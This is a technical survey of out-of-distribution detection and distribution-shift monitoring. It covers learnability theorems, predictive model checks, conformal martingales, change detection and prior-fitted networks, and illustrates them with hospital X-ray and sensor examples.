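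Zhang and Wischik (2022) argue in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* that many popular scores are likelihood ratios of this kind, with a proxy in place of the unknown p_out. The proxies include the uniform density behind Bishop's rule, the background model, the compression program, a model trained on a broad collection of images, and a model limited to small image patches. Each score works well to the extent that the real outsiders resemble its proxy.

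Even a classifier's entropy H(x) has a proxy, although nobody chose one. Zhang and Wischik write it as

$$p_{\text{proxy}}(x) \propto e^{H(x)}\,p_{\text{in}}(x)$$

and say they know of no work on what this distribution looks like. The formula gives part of the answer. For a classifier of three diseases, e^H lies between 1 and 3 (with H in nats), so the proxy is the familiar distribution with some extra weight on ambiguous images. A knee X-ray has practically no density under p_in and therefore practically none under the proxy. The outsiders for which entropy is the ideal score are ambiguous chest X-rays.

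The exponential is a convenience, since any increasing function of H would rank the images in the same order. One can turn almost any positive score into a likelihood ratio by multiplying it by p_in and rescaling. Having a proxy is therefore no argument for a score, but the proxy does help users see what kind of OOD input the score suits. D'Angelo and Henning make the related point that OOD inputs have no universal mathematical definition and that most methods assume their own without stating it.

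Zhang and Wischik leave open how to find a proxy that works for many outside sources. They suspect that large collections of real images work well as proxies because they resemble or overlap with the usual test datasets. That would fit Lee and Kang's finding that much of the gain from such images disappears on unseen datasets.

### A source that repeats one ordinary image

Suppose a fault makes a hospital's archive send the same ordinary chest X-ray to the classifier repeatedly. The new distribution puts all its probability on one image, which had practically none under the training distribution, so the two differ about as much as two distributions can. But a detector that evaluates each image separately will accept every copy, because each is an ordinary chest X-ray.

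A better score would not help unless its designer knew which image was going to get stuck. With that knowledge, the designer could write a rule that flags exactly that image, with almost no false alarms. Without it, we can treat the stuck image as a random draw from the training distribution. A detector with a 5% false alarm rate then has a 5% chance of flagging every copy and a 95% chance of flagging none. Averaged over the possible stuck images, the AUROC of any score is exactly 0.5, because it compares one random image from the training distribution with another.

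The classifier diagnoses the repeated image as well as before, so each input is fine on its own. But the other patients' images are missing, and a test that pools many inputs could detect this after a few copies.

### When outsiders can look familiar

In 2022 Fang, Li and colleagues, in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked when a detector can succeed without having seen any outsiders. They call a pair of distributions, one familiar and one outside, together with a mixing rate, a domain. The learner knows a list of possible domains but not which of them is real. It receives n labelled examples from the familiar distribution and picks a hypothesis h from a set 𝓗. Each hypothesis assigns every input either one of the known labels or the label "OOD". Its risk is its average loss (for simplicity, its error rate):

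$$R_D^{\alpha}(h) = R_D^{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha\,\big(R_D^{\text{out}}(h) - R_D^{\text{in}}(h)\big),$$

where "in" marks the average loss on familiar inputs and "out" the average loss on outsiders.

Detection is learnable, in the strong sense, if there is an algorithm A and a sequence ε(n) that shrinks to zero such that, for every domain D on the list and every α from 0 to 1,

$$\mathbb{E}_{S}\Big[R_D^{\alpha}(A(S)) - \inf_{h\in\mathcal{H}} R_D^{\alpha}(h)\Big] \le \varepsilon(n),$$

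where S is the training sample. The learner doesn't have to be perfect, but with enough data it has to come close to the best hypothesis in 𝓗. The weaker definition uses only the domain's own α, and the two agree when the list includes every mixing rate.

Their main tool is a condition that every learnable problem must satisfy:

$$\inf_{h} R_D^{\alpha}(h) = (1-\alpha)\inf_{h} R_D^{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha\inf_{h} R_D^{\text{out}}(h).$$

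The training sample contains no information about α, so the learner's choice cannot depend on it, and the risk of a fixed choice is linear in α. If the learner approaches the best possible risk at every α, then the best possible risk must also be linear in α.

That line bends when familiar and outside inputs overlap. Suppose 20% of familiar X-rays and 50% of outside ones are too blurred to tell apart, and the rest are easy to classify. A detector that accepts blurred images has a risk of 0.5α, and one that flags them has a risk of 0.2(1 − α). If 1% of inputs are outside ones, accepting is better (0.005 compared with 0.198). If 90% are, flagging is better (0.02 compared with 0.45). The training images are the same in both situations, so the same detector has to serve for both, even though none can be near the best in both.

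Fang and colleagues prove that detection is unlearnable whenever familiar inputs and outsiders overlap in some domain on the list and 𝓗 can bring the error on each to zero separately. The second condition is easy to meet with only one familiar class, because accepting every input gives zero error on familiar inputs and flagging every input gives zero error on outsiders. Detection is therefore unlearnable with any interesting set of hypotheses when every domain is possible. If there are several familiar classes that overlap each other, the error on familiar inputs cannot reach zero, and they conjecture that detection might then be learnable in special cases despite overlap with outsiders.

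AUROC does not depend on the unknown α, yet *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves similar results for AUROC, so α is not the whole difficulty. One of these results is close to the stuck X-ray example. Suppose two images each make up 10% of the familiar data, and the outside source repeats one of them. A learner that knew which one could rank that image as the most unusual and reach an AUROC of 0.95, short of 1 only because the image ties with its familiar copies. But the training data don't show which image the source repeats, and only one can rank first, so any single ranking averages at most 0.90 over the two possible sources.

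### When they cannot

Ruling out overlap is not enough either. Suppose a hospital's two scanners produce images with brightness between 1 and 2 and between 5 and 6, a fault produces values between 3 and 4, and every hypothesis accepts a single interval of brightness. The interval from 1 to 6 accepts all the good images, and an empty interval flags all the faulty ones, but no interval does both. The best risk is again a bent line. Fang and colleagues prove a general version of this result, under mild conditions, for any 𝓗 with a finite VC dimension, which guarantees learning in ordinary classification. (The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the hypotheses can split into accepted and flagged in every possible way.)

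They also identify cases in which detection is learnable:

- If the number of possible inputs is finite and familiar and outside inputs never coincide, a sufficiently large neural network will do. For a single familiar class, 𝓗 must contain practically every way of splitting the inputs.
- If only finitely many familiar distributions are possible, detection is learnable exactly when each of them has one hypothesis that is nearly optimal both for the familiar data and for every outside source that could accompany it. (This result assumes a bounded input space.)
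- If some hypothesis always makes zero errors, 𝓗 is not too complex, and the inputs as a whole have a density between two fixed positive bounds over a region of finite size, detection is learnable. The upper bound prevents outsiders from crowding into a tiny region that the detector has wrongly accepted.

The finite case offers little practical help with digital images, because there are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible colour images of just 32 × 32 pixels. A detector that accepts only images it has already seen would satisfy the theorem in the limit, but in a real hospital it would flag almost every new patient's image. Fang and colleagues conclude that researchers should not expect a universal detector and should design different ones for different situations. They consider detection learnable with suitable hypotheses when outsiders are far from the familiar data, and leave open the theory for outsiders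 that resemble it.

### Letting the sample size depend on the problem

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, get more positive results by relaxing the definition of learnability. Detection is uniformly learnable if one sample size, fixed by the desired accuracy and confidence, is enough for every domain on the list. It is non-uniformly learnable if the learner may keep drawing examples until it meets its own stopping criterion, as long as it is certain to stop eventually. They assume that familiar and outside inputs never overlap, so it no longer matters whether the learner is given α.

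Their basic procedure is cautious. It accepts an input only if no domain that is consistent with the training data could produce that input from outside. This never accepts an outsider, so the remaining question is how many familiar inputs it flags by mistake. The table gives their results for data in two or more dimensions:

| Assumed besides no overlap | Non-uniformly learnable | Uniformly learnable | What the detector accepts |
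|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No | |
| A gap wider than τ | Yes | If the familiar region has a known maximum diameter | Balls of radius τ around training inputs |
| Smooth density of outsiders | Yes | Same condition | Small balls around training inputs |
| Smooth density of familiar inputs | Yes | Same condition | Regions of high estimated density |
| Convex familiar region | No | No | |
| Convex region and a continuous familiar distribution | Yes | No | The convex hull of the training inputs |

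The first row fails for much the same reason as the stuck X-ray. Suppose there are a million equally common familiar images and the outside source repeats one further image. After 1,000 training images, a detector that flags every unseen image flags 99.9% of familiar inputs, and one that accepts unseen images misses the outside image. A million training images would help, but the learner needs a rule for when to stop. While few images have come up twice, it cannot distinguish a million possibilities from a billion. Garov and Chaudhuri show that every learning rule has an expected risk of at least α(1 − α) in some domain. This bound is 0.25 when half the inputs come from the outside source. Their proof also refutes a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that detection is learnable whenever some hypothesis makes no errors and 𝓗 is simple enough for ordinary classification.

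A gap solves this because, if every outsider is more than τ away from every familiar input, nothing within τ of a training image can be an outsider. Smoothness works similarly. The density of outsiders is zero at each training image, and if it can rise by at most one unit per unit of distance, then in one dimension at most 1% of outsiders lie within 0.1 of any given training image. If the familiar region is convex, everything between training images is familiar too. This doesn't help if nearly all the familiar data lie on the edge of a disc, because the convex hull of any finite sample touches the edge only at the sampled points. A continuous distribution avoids this problem because it puts no probability on the edge.

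These guarantees are hard to use for images. The user has to know τ or the degree of smoothness beforehand, and can't use in-distribution data to confirm an assumption about out-of-distribution data. Distance and smoothness also depend on the coordinates, as density does in Le Lan and Dinh's argument. The number of samples needed can also be enormous. Covering a square with sides of length 2 takes at least six balls of radius τ = 0.5, and covering a ten-dimensional cube with the same side length takes more than 400,000. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data have some helpful structure of this kind, but acknowledge that their results do not yet explain that success.

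### Shifts that the user can name

All these theorems concern the worst case. A problem counts as unlearnable if every algorithm fails on at least one domain, even one that would never arise in a hospital. Garov and Chaudhuri expect more positive results for average cases, and for detectors that receive a batch of test inputs and could use it to estimate α. They also question the usual definition of an error. If a familiar input and an outside input are identical, a fixed classifier treats them identically, so trying to flag only one of them makes little sense.

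The theorems also don't apply to a user who can say what the out-of-distribution inputs will be. For example, a hospital worried about knee X-rays in its chest clinic can collect several thousand of them and train a network to distinguish them from chest X-rays. This is ordinary classification with examples of both classes, and the network's output estimates the likelihood ratio used in the Neyman-Pearson lemma. The hospital can also measure the error rate on held-out knee images. That rate will hold as long as the knee images that arrive by mistake resemble those in the collection, but it doesn't measure how well the network detects other images, such as elbow X-rays.

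## Testing whether a whole batch or stream still fits

A hospital often cannot predict which unfamiliar images it will receive, but it can check whether its recent data as a whole fit its model. Many observations together can reveal a problem that no single one shows, such as a faulty archive sending the same ordinary chest X-ray repeatedly.

### Checking a model against its own forecasts

A predictive check simulates data from the model and compares them with the real data. In 1980 George Box proposed a version that uses the model as it stands before it has seen any data. To simulate a dataset y, the analyst draws a parameter θ from the prior and then generates data with that θ, so the simulated data follow

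$$p(y) = \int p(y \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)\,d\theta.$$

This is a prior predictive check. A posterior predictive check draws θ from the posterior instead. Donald Rubin described the idea in 1984, and Andrew Gelman, Xiao-Li Meng and Hal Stern worked it out more fully in 1996. If y is the real dataset and yʳᵉᵖ a simulated one of the same size, the simulated data follow

$$p(y^{\text{rep}} \mid y) = \int p(y^{\text{rep}} \mid \theta)\,p(\theta \mid y)\,d\theta.$$

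The analyst chooses a statistic T, such as the mean or the largest value, and computes it for the real dataset and for many simulated ones. The p-value is the share of simulated datasets with a larger T than the real one:

$$\Pr\big(T(y^{\text{rep}}) > T(y) \mid y\big).$$

A value close to 0 or 1 means that the model rarely produces data like the real ones in this respect.

Prior and posterior predictive checks can disagree. Suppose the prior on a sensor's mean is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 10, and 1,000 readings with noise variance 1 average 50. The prior predictive check fails because 50 is five standard deviations from the expected average. A posterior predictive check on the mean passes because the readings have moved the posterior to about 50. The prior was badly wrong, but after this many readings it barely affects the forecasts.

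In the two-peaked example, half the data lie around −3 and half around 3, while the model assumes a single normal distribution with variance 1. A posterior predictive check on the mean passes with a p-value of 0.5. A check on the share of data within 1 of the centre fails because the model predicts about 68%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points in a sample of 1,000, and the actual share is about 2%.

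The result therefore depends on the statistic. Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, recommend choosing one that is sensitive to errors that would spoil the conclusions the analyst needs. They generally prefer graphs to p-values, partly because they already know their models are false and want to learn how the models fail. A p-value also depends heavily on the amount of data. If the true share within 1 of the centre were 67% instead of 68.3%, the difference would be 0.9 standard deviations with 1,000 observations and nearly nine with 100,000. In both cases, it would matter little for most purposes.

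Gelman and Shalizi describe how checks changed a model of American voters. The first version let the Republican vote differ between states but assumed that income had the same effect in all of them. Graphs of the survey answers against the fitted curves showed a poor match, so the researchers let the effect of income vary too. They found a much larger gap between rich and poor voters in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. After the 2008 election this model also failed, especially when they added ethnic groups, so they expanded it again, without ever computing the probability that any of these models was true.

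### Using the same data twice

The check on the mean in the two-peaked example could not have failed. The posterior is centred on the sample mean x̄, so the means of the simulated datasets are spread symmetrically around x̄ and the p-value is 0.5 whatever the data are. This happens because the analyst uses the same data to fit and test the model. The effect is weaker for other statistics, but their p-values still tend to be closer to 0.5 than those of an ordinary test, so the check misses some real problems.

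One remedy is to test the model on data held out from the fit. Suppose the analyst splits 1,000 two-peaked observations at random, fits the model to one half and checks the mean of the other. Under the model, the difference between the two means has a standard deviation of 0.063, but the actual standard deviation is 0.2. At the 5% level, the model now fails the check about 54% of the time. The check can therefore detect that the model understates the variance, even though the statistic is still only a mean.

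Splitting the data by time can reveal a change in the source. Suppose 500 readings around 0 are followed by 500 around 1. A model fitted to all of them has a mean of 0.5 and passes the check on the mean, but if the model is fitted only to the first half, its prediction for the mean of the second half is off by about 16 standard deviations.

Statisticians disagree about how serious the loss of power is. Gelman (2008), in *Comment*, welcomes a check based on cross-validation, which holds out each part of the data in turn, but does not share the aim of rejecting true models at a fixed rate. He uses checks to understand how the model and the data differ. The objection to using the data twice is stronger for someone who needs a known error rate, such as a hospital deciding whether to switch off an alarm system.

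### Whether checking is part of Bayesian inference

Gelman and Shalizi argue that these checks lie outside Bayesian updating. They compare a statistician who uses Bayes' rule to an employer whose agent is certain that one of the listed hypotheses is exactly true. The statistician doesn't share this certainty and so has to supervise the agent by other means, which they call "non-Bayesian checking of Bayesian models". A predictive check can count against a model even when nobody has a better one. In their example, the orbit of Mercury and several other anomalies showed around 1900 that Newtonian physics needed replacing, before relativity and quantum mechanics existed.

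Kruschke (2013), in *Posterior predictive checks can and should be Bayesian*, agrees that the check frees the analyst from the initial set of models, but holds that the process can remain Bayesian, for example by estimating a broader model that includes the old one. If the analyst gives the correct two-peaked distribution a prior weight of one in a million, it typically overtakes the best single normal after four observations, because it gains about 3.8 nats of log-likelihood per observation. No separate check is then necessary. Morey, Romeijn and Rouder (2013), in *The humble Bayesian*, also accept the criticism of Bayesianism without model checking, but disagree with Gelman and Shalizi about Bayesian confirmation theory, in which evidence changes the probabilities of hypotheses.

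The reply works once somebody has thought of the two peaks. Before that, the analyst needs a reason to look for a broader model, and a failed check provides one even when no specific alternative has been proposed. The dispute is mostly about what to call this step, since in practice both sides would examine the misfit and then fit a better model.

### When the model is a simulator

Some models are programs that can easily generate data but whose likelihood is too hard to calculate. *Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Kelly, Warne and colleagues, 2025) reviews methods for fitting them. The simplest form of approximate Bayesian computation draws a parameter from the prior, simulates a dataset with it, and reduces that dataset to a few summary numbers. It keeps the parameter if these numbers are within some tolerance of the same summaries of the real data. The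 parameters it keeps approximate the posterior.

A misspecified simulator may be unable to reproduce the real data's summaries at any parameter value. If the summaries are the mean and variance of 1,000 observations, the two-peaked data give about 0 and 10. A simulator that generates normal data with variance 1 can match the mean, but nearly all its variances fall between 0.85 and 1.15. With a tolerance of 0.5, the method would reject every simulation, which clearly warns the analyst of the misfit. An analyst who widens the tolerance until enough simulations pass will get a posterior as usual. If the mean is the only summary, the simulator can match it, so the analyst gets no warning.

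Newer methods train a neural network on simulated datasets to turn summaries directly into a posterior. The network returns a posterior for a variance of 10 even if no variance in its training data exceeded 1.2. Checking whether the real summaries resemble the simulated ones is itself an out-of-distribution detection problem. Kelly and colleagues also recommend posterior predictive checks as part of repeatedly fitting and improving the model.

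### Comparing two samples

A two-sample test compares recent data with earlier data and needs no model of either. In a permutation test, the analyst computes a difference between the samples, such as the difference in means, then shuffles the observations between the samples many times and recomputes the difference after each shuffle. If 1% of the shuffles give a difference at least as large as the original, the p-value is about 0.01.

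A difference in means misses changes of shape, so many tests use a kernel k(x, x′), which is large when two observations are similar. For independent draws x and x′ from the old source and y and y′ from the new one, the squared maximum mean discrepancy is

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)].$$

Suppose a chest X-ray has a similarity of 1 to itself and 0.1 on average to other chest X-rays. When nothing has changed, the three terms cancel, giving 0.1 + 0.1 − 0.2 = 0. If the archive repeats one ordinary X-ray, the result is 0.1 + 1 − 0.2 = 0.9.

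In *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026) note that suitable kernels can respond to very broad classes of change, but that comparing all pairs of observations is slow in a live stream. Faster approximations depend on choices such as how long a window of recent data to use. Repeated testing also makes false alarms more likely. If a hospital runs an independent test at the 5% level every day, the probability of at least one false alarm in 100 days is over 99%.

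### Conformal p-values

A conformal p-value turns any detector's score into a probability statement. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, explain the standard method. The user trains a detector on some familiar data and computes its scores Sᵢ on n other familiar inputs, the calibration set. The p-value of a new input with score S is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : S_i \ge S\}}{n+1}.$$

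If 4 of 99 calibration scores are at least as high as the new one, p is 5/100 = 0.05. A familiar input has at most a 5% chance of getting a p-value of 0.05 or lower. This guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration inputs and the new input is equally probable. Even with a useless detector, the false alarm rate stays within the 5% limit, but the test rarely detects unfamiliar inputs.

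A batch of inputs needs a stricter threshold than a single input. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure sorts the m p-values and finds the largest k for which the kth smallest is at most kα/m. It then flags the k inputs with the smallest p-values, and is designed to keep the expected share of false alarms among them below α. In the earlier example of 100,000 X-rays with 100 unfamiliar ones, flagging every p-value below 0.05 produced about 5,000 false alarms. With α = 10%, even a detector that separates the unfamiliar images perfectly would have to give them p-values of about 100 × 0.1/100,000 = 0.0001. The smallest possible p-value with n calibration images is 1/(n + 1), so the hospital would need about 10,000 of them.

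In a demonstration on space shuttle data with α = 20%, the procedure flagged 99% of the anomalies, and 18% of its alarms were false. The anomalies in this dataset are evidently easy to detect, so the result is better evidence that the procedure controls errors than that it would perform as well on other data.

### Betting against the hypothesis of no change

A stream also requires combining the p-values into a single measure of evidence that someone can check at any time. In 2003, Vladimir Vovk and colleagues introduced a way to do this that ranks each new score among all the scores so far and breaks ties at random. If the data are exchangeable, the resulting p-values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1.

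A gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the p-values are not uniform. The bet is a non-negative function f that averages 1 over the interval from 0 to 1, and each new p-value multiplies the wealth by f(p):

$$M_t = \prod_{i=1}^{t} f(p_i).$$

When nothing has changed, the expected wealth stays at 1. A process with this property is a martingale, and this one is called a conformal test martingale. The bet f(p) = 0.5/√p increases the wealth when the p-value is below 0.25 and reduces it when the p-value is above 0.25. A p-value of 0.01 multiplies the wealth by 5, and a p-value of 1 halves it. Three p-values of 0.01 in a row multiply the wealth by 125.

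Ville's inequality limits how often this happens by chance. If nothing has changed, then for any c > 1,

$$\Pr\big(M_t \ge c \text{ for some } t\big) \le \frac{1}{c}.$$

This is because a gambler could stop on first reaching c. The expected wealth would then be at least c times the probability of ever reaching c, and fair bets cannot raise the expected wealth above 1. If the monitor raises an alarm when wealth reaches 100, its chance of ever raising a false alarm is therefore at most 1%, however long it runs. The three p-values of 0.01 would be enough to trigger this alarm. Unlike the Bayesian changepoint models described earlier, this guarantee doesn't require a likelihood and a prior for each new segment, although the speed of detection still depends on the score and the bet.

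### Adapting to a mild shift

A conformal martingale detects any departure from exchangeability, including harmless ones. *WATCH*, by Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), is a method that adapts to mild covariate shift and sounds an alarm only if the adaptation fails. Its main monitor scores each case by the prediction error, so it needs the correct answers. It gives each earlier case a weight:

$$p = \sum_i w_i\Big[\mathbf{1}\{v_i > v\} + u\,\mathbf{1}\{v_i = v\}\Big], \qquad w_i \propto \frac{g(x_i)}{f(x_i)}.$$

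Here v is the new score, the sum includes the new case, and u is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. The densities f and g describe the inputs before and after the shift. A classifier trained to distinguish old inputs from new ones estimates the ratio of the two densities.

Suppose half the earlier patients are young and half are old, and the model's error is larger for every old patient than for every young one. An old patient's unweighted p-value is then spread evenly between 0 and 0.5. If 90% of new patients are old, 90% of the new p-values fall below 0.5, and a bet on small p-values makes money even though the model works as well as before for each age group. Weighting each earlier old patient by 1.8 and each young one by 0.2 corrects for the change in age mix. Old patients' p-values are then spread evenly between 0 and 0.9 and young patients' between 0.9 and 1, so all the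 new p-values together are uniform again.

A second monitor examines only the inputs. When it detects a change, the main monitor starts to adapt. If the main monitor then raises no alarm, the shift was mild. If both monitors raise an alarm, Prinster and colleagues diagnose a covariate shift too severe for the adaptation to handle. If only the main monitor does, they diagnose a concept shift. These diagnoses are less certain when several things change at once, which Butler and colleagues consider the usual case in healthcare. A concept shift alongside a change in the inputs would set off both monitors and look like an extreme covariate shift. An alarm could also mean that the classifier estimated the density ratio badly.

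Prinster and colleagues tested *WATCH* on a survey of medical spending, where they changed the mix of people after 500 cases. The standard martingale raised an alarm, even though the prediction intervals contained the true value more often than the intended 90%. *WATCH* raised no alarm and narrowed its intervals while keeping to the 90% target. On CIFAR-10 photographs, it raised no alarm when part of the stream was mildly or moderately brightened, but did when 70% of the images were severely brightened. The standard method reacted even to mild brightening. The image results are averages of only five runs.

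They also measured how many cases passed between a concept shift and the alarm, averaged over 200 runs. The last column tracks directly how often the prediction intervals miss the true value, using an earlier method by Podkopaev and Ramdas:

| Dataset | *WATCH* | Standard conformal martingale | Direct tracking of misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 115 | 537 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 192 | 603 |
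| Superconductors | 173 | 170 | 803 |

The conformal methods were more than three times as fast as direct tracking. The weights made no difference to speed, but they help avoid unnecessary alarms. Under a looser criterion that tolerates occasional false alarms, the conformal methods' lead over direct tracking was smaller, and it disappeared on the bicycle data.

The false alarm guarantee holds only if the estimated density ratio is correct. Earlier versions of the paper also omitted an assumption from the theorem on the independence of the weighted p-values. Prinster and colleagues added it after finding a counterexample with three observations. The assumption holds in the covariate-shift setting they test, so the correction doesn't affect their experiments.

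### Slow alarms after a long quiet period

The wealth tends to shrink while nothing has changed. With the bet 0.5/√p and uniform p-values, its natural logarithm falls by about 0.19 per reading on average. After 1,000 such readings the wealth is typically around 10⁻⁸⁴, although its expected value is still 1 because of extremely rare lucky streaks. Reaching 100 from there would take about 123 p-values of 0.01 in a row, compared with three from a starting wealth of 1.

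Bhattacharyya and Ramdas show that this can make standard conformal methods needlessly slow. In one of their examples, the delay is at least about 9% of the length of the quiet period, even though the bet is ideal for the new distribution. A good method's delay grows only with the logarithm of that length. Mixing many bets does not solve the problem if they all start at the first reading.

Their solution is to start a new martingale at every reading and give each a share of the initial wealth. Suppose the one that starts at reading 1,001 gets 1/70,000. If the change happens at that moment, this martingale has lost nothing during the quiet period, and ten p-values of 0.01 raise it to over 100. As long as the shares add up to at most one, Ville's inequality still applies to the total. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas also learn the score from earlier data and prove that, for late changes, the delay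 is then approximately

$$\frac{\log T}{\mathrm{KL}(P_1\,\|\,P_0)},$$

where T is the number of readings before the change and P₀ and P₁ are the distributions before and after it. No method with the same control of false alarms can do better to first order.

In simulations, the mean of normally distributed readings rose from 0 to 1.2. When the change came after 2,000 quiet readings, the method with restarts detected it in all 50 runs, with a median delay of 34.5 readings. The version without restarts did not detect it in any run within another 10,000 readings. The difference is so large partly because both used the bet 0.15p⁻⁰·⁸⁵, which typically loses about 65% of the wealth per quiet reading, compared with 18% for 0.5/√p. When the change came after only 250 quiet readings, the method with restarts detected it in 28% of runs. These simulations used a fixed score, so they do not test the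 learned version that the theorem covers.

Any method has trouble detecting a change that comes after only a few readings. If a stream changes after 250 readings, only those 250 readings distinguish it from a stream that followed the new distribution from the start. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that if a detector limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm under every distribution, it is not guaranteed to detect every possible change that occurs at a fixed early time.

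A user who tolerates occasional false alarms can control the average run length instead, which is the expected time until the first one. An e-detector is a non-negative process D that satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[D_\tau] \le \mathbb{E}[\tau]$$

for every stopping rule τ when nothing has changed. One can build it by giving a full unit of wealth to a new martingale at every reading. If the alarm sounds when D reaches 10,000, the expected time until a false alarm is at least 10,000 readings. In this setting too, standard conformal methods can be slow, with delays that grow like the square root of the chosen run length instead of its logarithm. One of the examples behind this claim uses a bet that pays off when p-values rise on average, while the change only moves them towards the middle. Its slowness comes from a badly chosen bet, which is why the new method mixes many bets as well as restarting.

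### A fixed reference sample

A change can also become harder to detect as new data are added to the data used for comparison. Suppose that after 1,000 scores a change makes every later score higher than all of the first 1,000. The first new score ranks above all the earlier ones, but after 1,000 new scores, the next one ranks on average at about the 75th percentile. Liu, Prinster and Orabona avoid this in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) by always comparing new scores with a fixed reference sample, an approach that Shaer and colleagues introduced earlier that year.

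A finite reference sample gives slightly wrong p-values, so each bet includes a penalty:

$$b(\eta,p) = 1 + \kappa\left(\eta\left(p-\tfrac{1}{2}\right) - |\eta|\,\epsilon(p)\right).$$

Here p is the share of reference scores that are no higher than the new score, η (between −1 and 1) is the direction and size of the bet, ε(p) is the margin of error and κ is a scaling constant. With 1,000 reference scores and 95% confidence, a standard formula gives a margin of 0.043, so a bet gains only if p differs from 1/2 by more than 0.043 in the chosen direction. The 5% chance that the reference sample is unrepresentative raises the bound on the false alarm rate from a nominal 5% to 9.75%.

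Shaer and colleagues' detector needs several settings whose best values depend on when the shift will happen. Liu and colleagues treat each bet as an investment split between cash, a bet that p will be high and a bet that it will be low. Their detector averages over all fixed splits, weighted by how much each has earned, and starts a new round of betting at every reading with a share of the initial wealth. The user chooses only the two error levels. Liu and colleagues prove that the delay grows with the logarithm of the time before the shift, and that no detector can avoid this growth if it keeps the probability of ever raising a false alarm below a fixed limit.

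When the mean of simulated scores rose by one standard deviation, the earlier detector's median delay was 24 readings if the shift came immediately and 216 if it came after 4,000 readings without a shift. For the latest shifts simulated, the new detector was 2.0 to 4.2 times as fast. In another test, the detectors monitored the entropy of an image classifier's predictions as its input changed from clean ImageNet photographs to corrupted ones. After 8,000 clean images, the new detector's median delay was 51 images, compared with 245 for the earlier one. With 1,000 reference images and a shift after 125, however, the older methods were faster because they placed no bets during an initial warm-up.

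The guarantee of fast detection applies only if the average p-value moves away from 1/2 by more than the average margin of error. For example, if the score is a sensor's reading and the readings change from a single peak around 0 to equal peaks at −3 and 3, the average p-value stays at 1/2. None of the detector's possible bets then gains in the long run. Scoring each reading by its distance from 0 would reveal the change quickly, just as checking the share of data near the centre revealed the misfit that checking the mean missed.

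### Why unlabelled data cannot reveal a pure concept shift

No choice of score helps with a pure concept shift such as the new definition of sepsis. A monitor without labels computes its alarm from the inputs alone, and their joint distribution stays the same, so

$$\Pr(\text{alarm} \mid \text{labels changed}) = \Pr(\text{alarm} \mid \text{nothing changed}).$$

If the monitor has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, it also has at most a 1% chance of ever detecting the new definition. The same is true of monitors that use a model's predictions, confidence or internal features, or the disagreement among several models, because all of these are computed from the inputs. More data and better networks cannot change this limit.

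In practice, concept shifts often come with a change in the inputs, which a monitor may detect. *WATCH* can diagnose a concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged only because its main monitor receives the correct answers.

A few labels can be enough to detect a change. Suppose a sepsis model is wrong for 10% of patients under the old definition and 30% under the new one. A gambler can multiply their wealth by 3 after each error and by 7/9 after each correct prediction. This bet is fair as long as the error rate is 10%, since 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 7/9 = 1. At an error rate of 30%, the natural logarithm of the wealth grows by about 0.15 per label on average, so the wealth takes roughly 30 labels to grow from 1 to 100. If doctors check the diagnoses of a random tenth of patients, the alarm comes after about 300 patients, plus however long the checks take.

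## Networks trained in advance on a fixed prior

A hospital with a few hundred labelled patient records can use a prior-fitted network (PFN) instead of training its own classifier. The network takes the labelled records and those of new patients as input, and returns diagnoses for the new patients without changing its weights. It can do this because its designers trained it beforehand on millions of artificial datasets. The program they wrote to generate those datasets acts as a fixed prior.

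Samuel Müller and colleagues introduced PFNs in 2022. TabPFN and TabICL, two of the best-known examples, work on tables with one row per case.

### From simulated datasets to a forecast

Each round of training starts by drawing a random process θ from the prior p(θ). For TabPFN, this is typically a structural causal model, a randomly generated set of variables in which each variable depends on some of the others plus noise. The process generates a labelled support set D and further cases called queries. The network receives D and the inputs x of a query, and returns a probability q(y | x, D) for each possible label y. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce the average of −log q(y | x, D) at the correct label. As *Position* (2025) notes, the designers train the network only once for each prior.

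The average loss is smallest when the network's output equals the Bayesian predictive distribution,

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, \theta)\,p(\theta \mid D)\,d\theta.$$

A PFN for coin tosses shows why. Suppose the program draws a bias from the uniform prior, then tosses the coin four times for the support set and once more for the query. Among the simulated runs that begin with three heads and a tail, the fifth toss comes up heads two thirds of the time. The forecast with the lowest average loss on those runs is therefore 2/3, the same value Bayes' rule gave for the bent coin, and the network arrives at it without computing a posterior over biases.

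The network learns this only for the kinds of dataset that the program generates. Suppose the program draws only biases below 0.7, and a user supplies a record of 900 heads in 1,000 tosses. Exact inference forecasts heads with a probability of 0.699, because the posterior is concentrated just below 0.7. The network's training data contained practically no such records, so its training does not determine its forecast. *Causal Foundation Models* (2026) therefore recommends a prior with the broadest possible coverage.

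### Unfamiliar datasets and unfamiliar queries

A PFN can fail when the user's whole dataset comes from a process outside the prior. An example for the coin network is a tossing machine that tends to repeat its last result. *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference* (2026) warns that a mismatch between the prior and the true process can systematically distort predictions, including estimates of treatment effects.

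Poor results do not prove a mismatch, however. Pickens, Gohel and Satya (2026), in *Pre-trained Tabular Foundation Models as Versatile Summary Networks for Neural Posterior Estimation*, used TabPFN to infer the parameters of simulators. On two standard simulators, the TabPFN-based methods stayed inaccurate however many simulations they received, while several other methods improved. Pickens and colleagues conclude that such errors depend on how one extracts an answer from the network.

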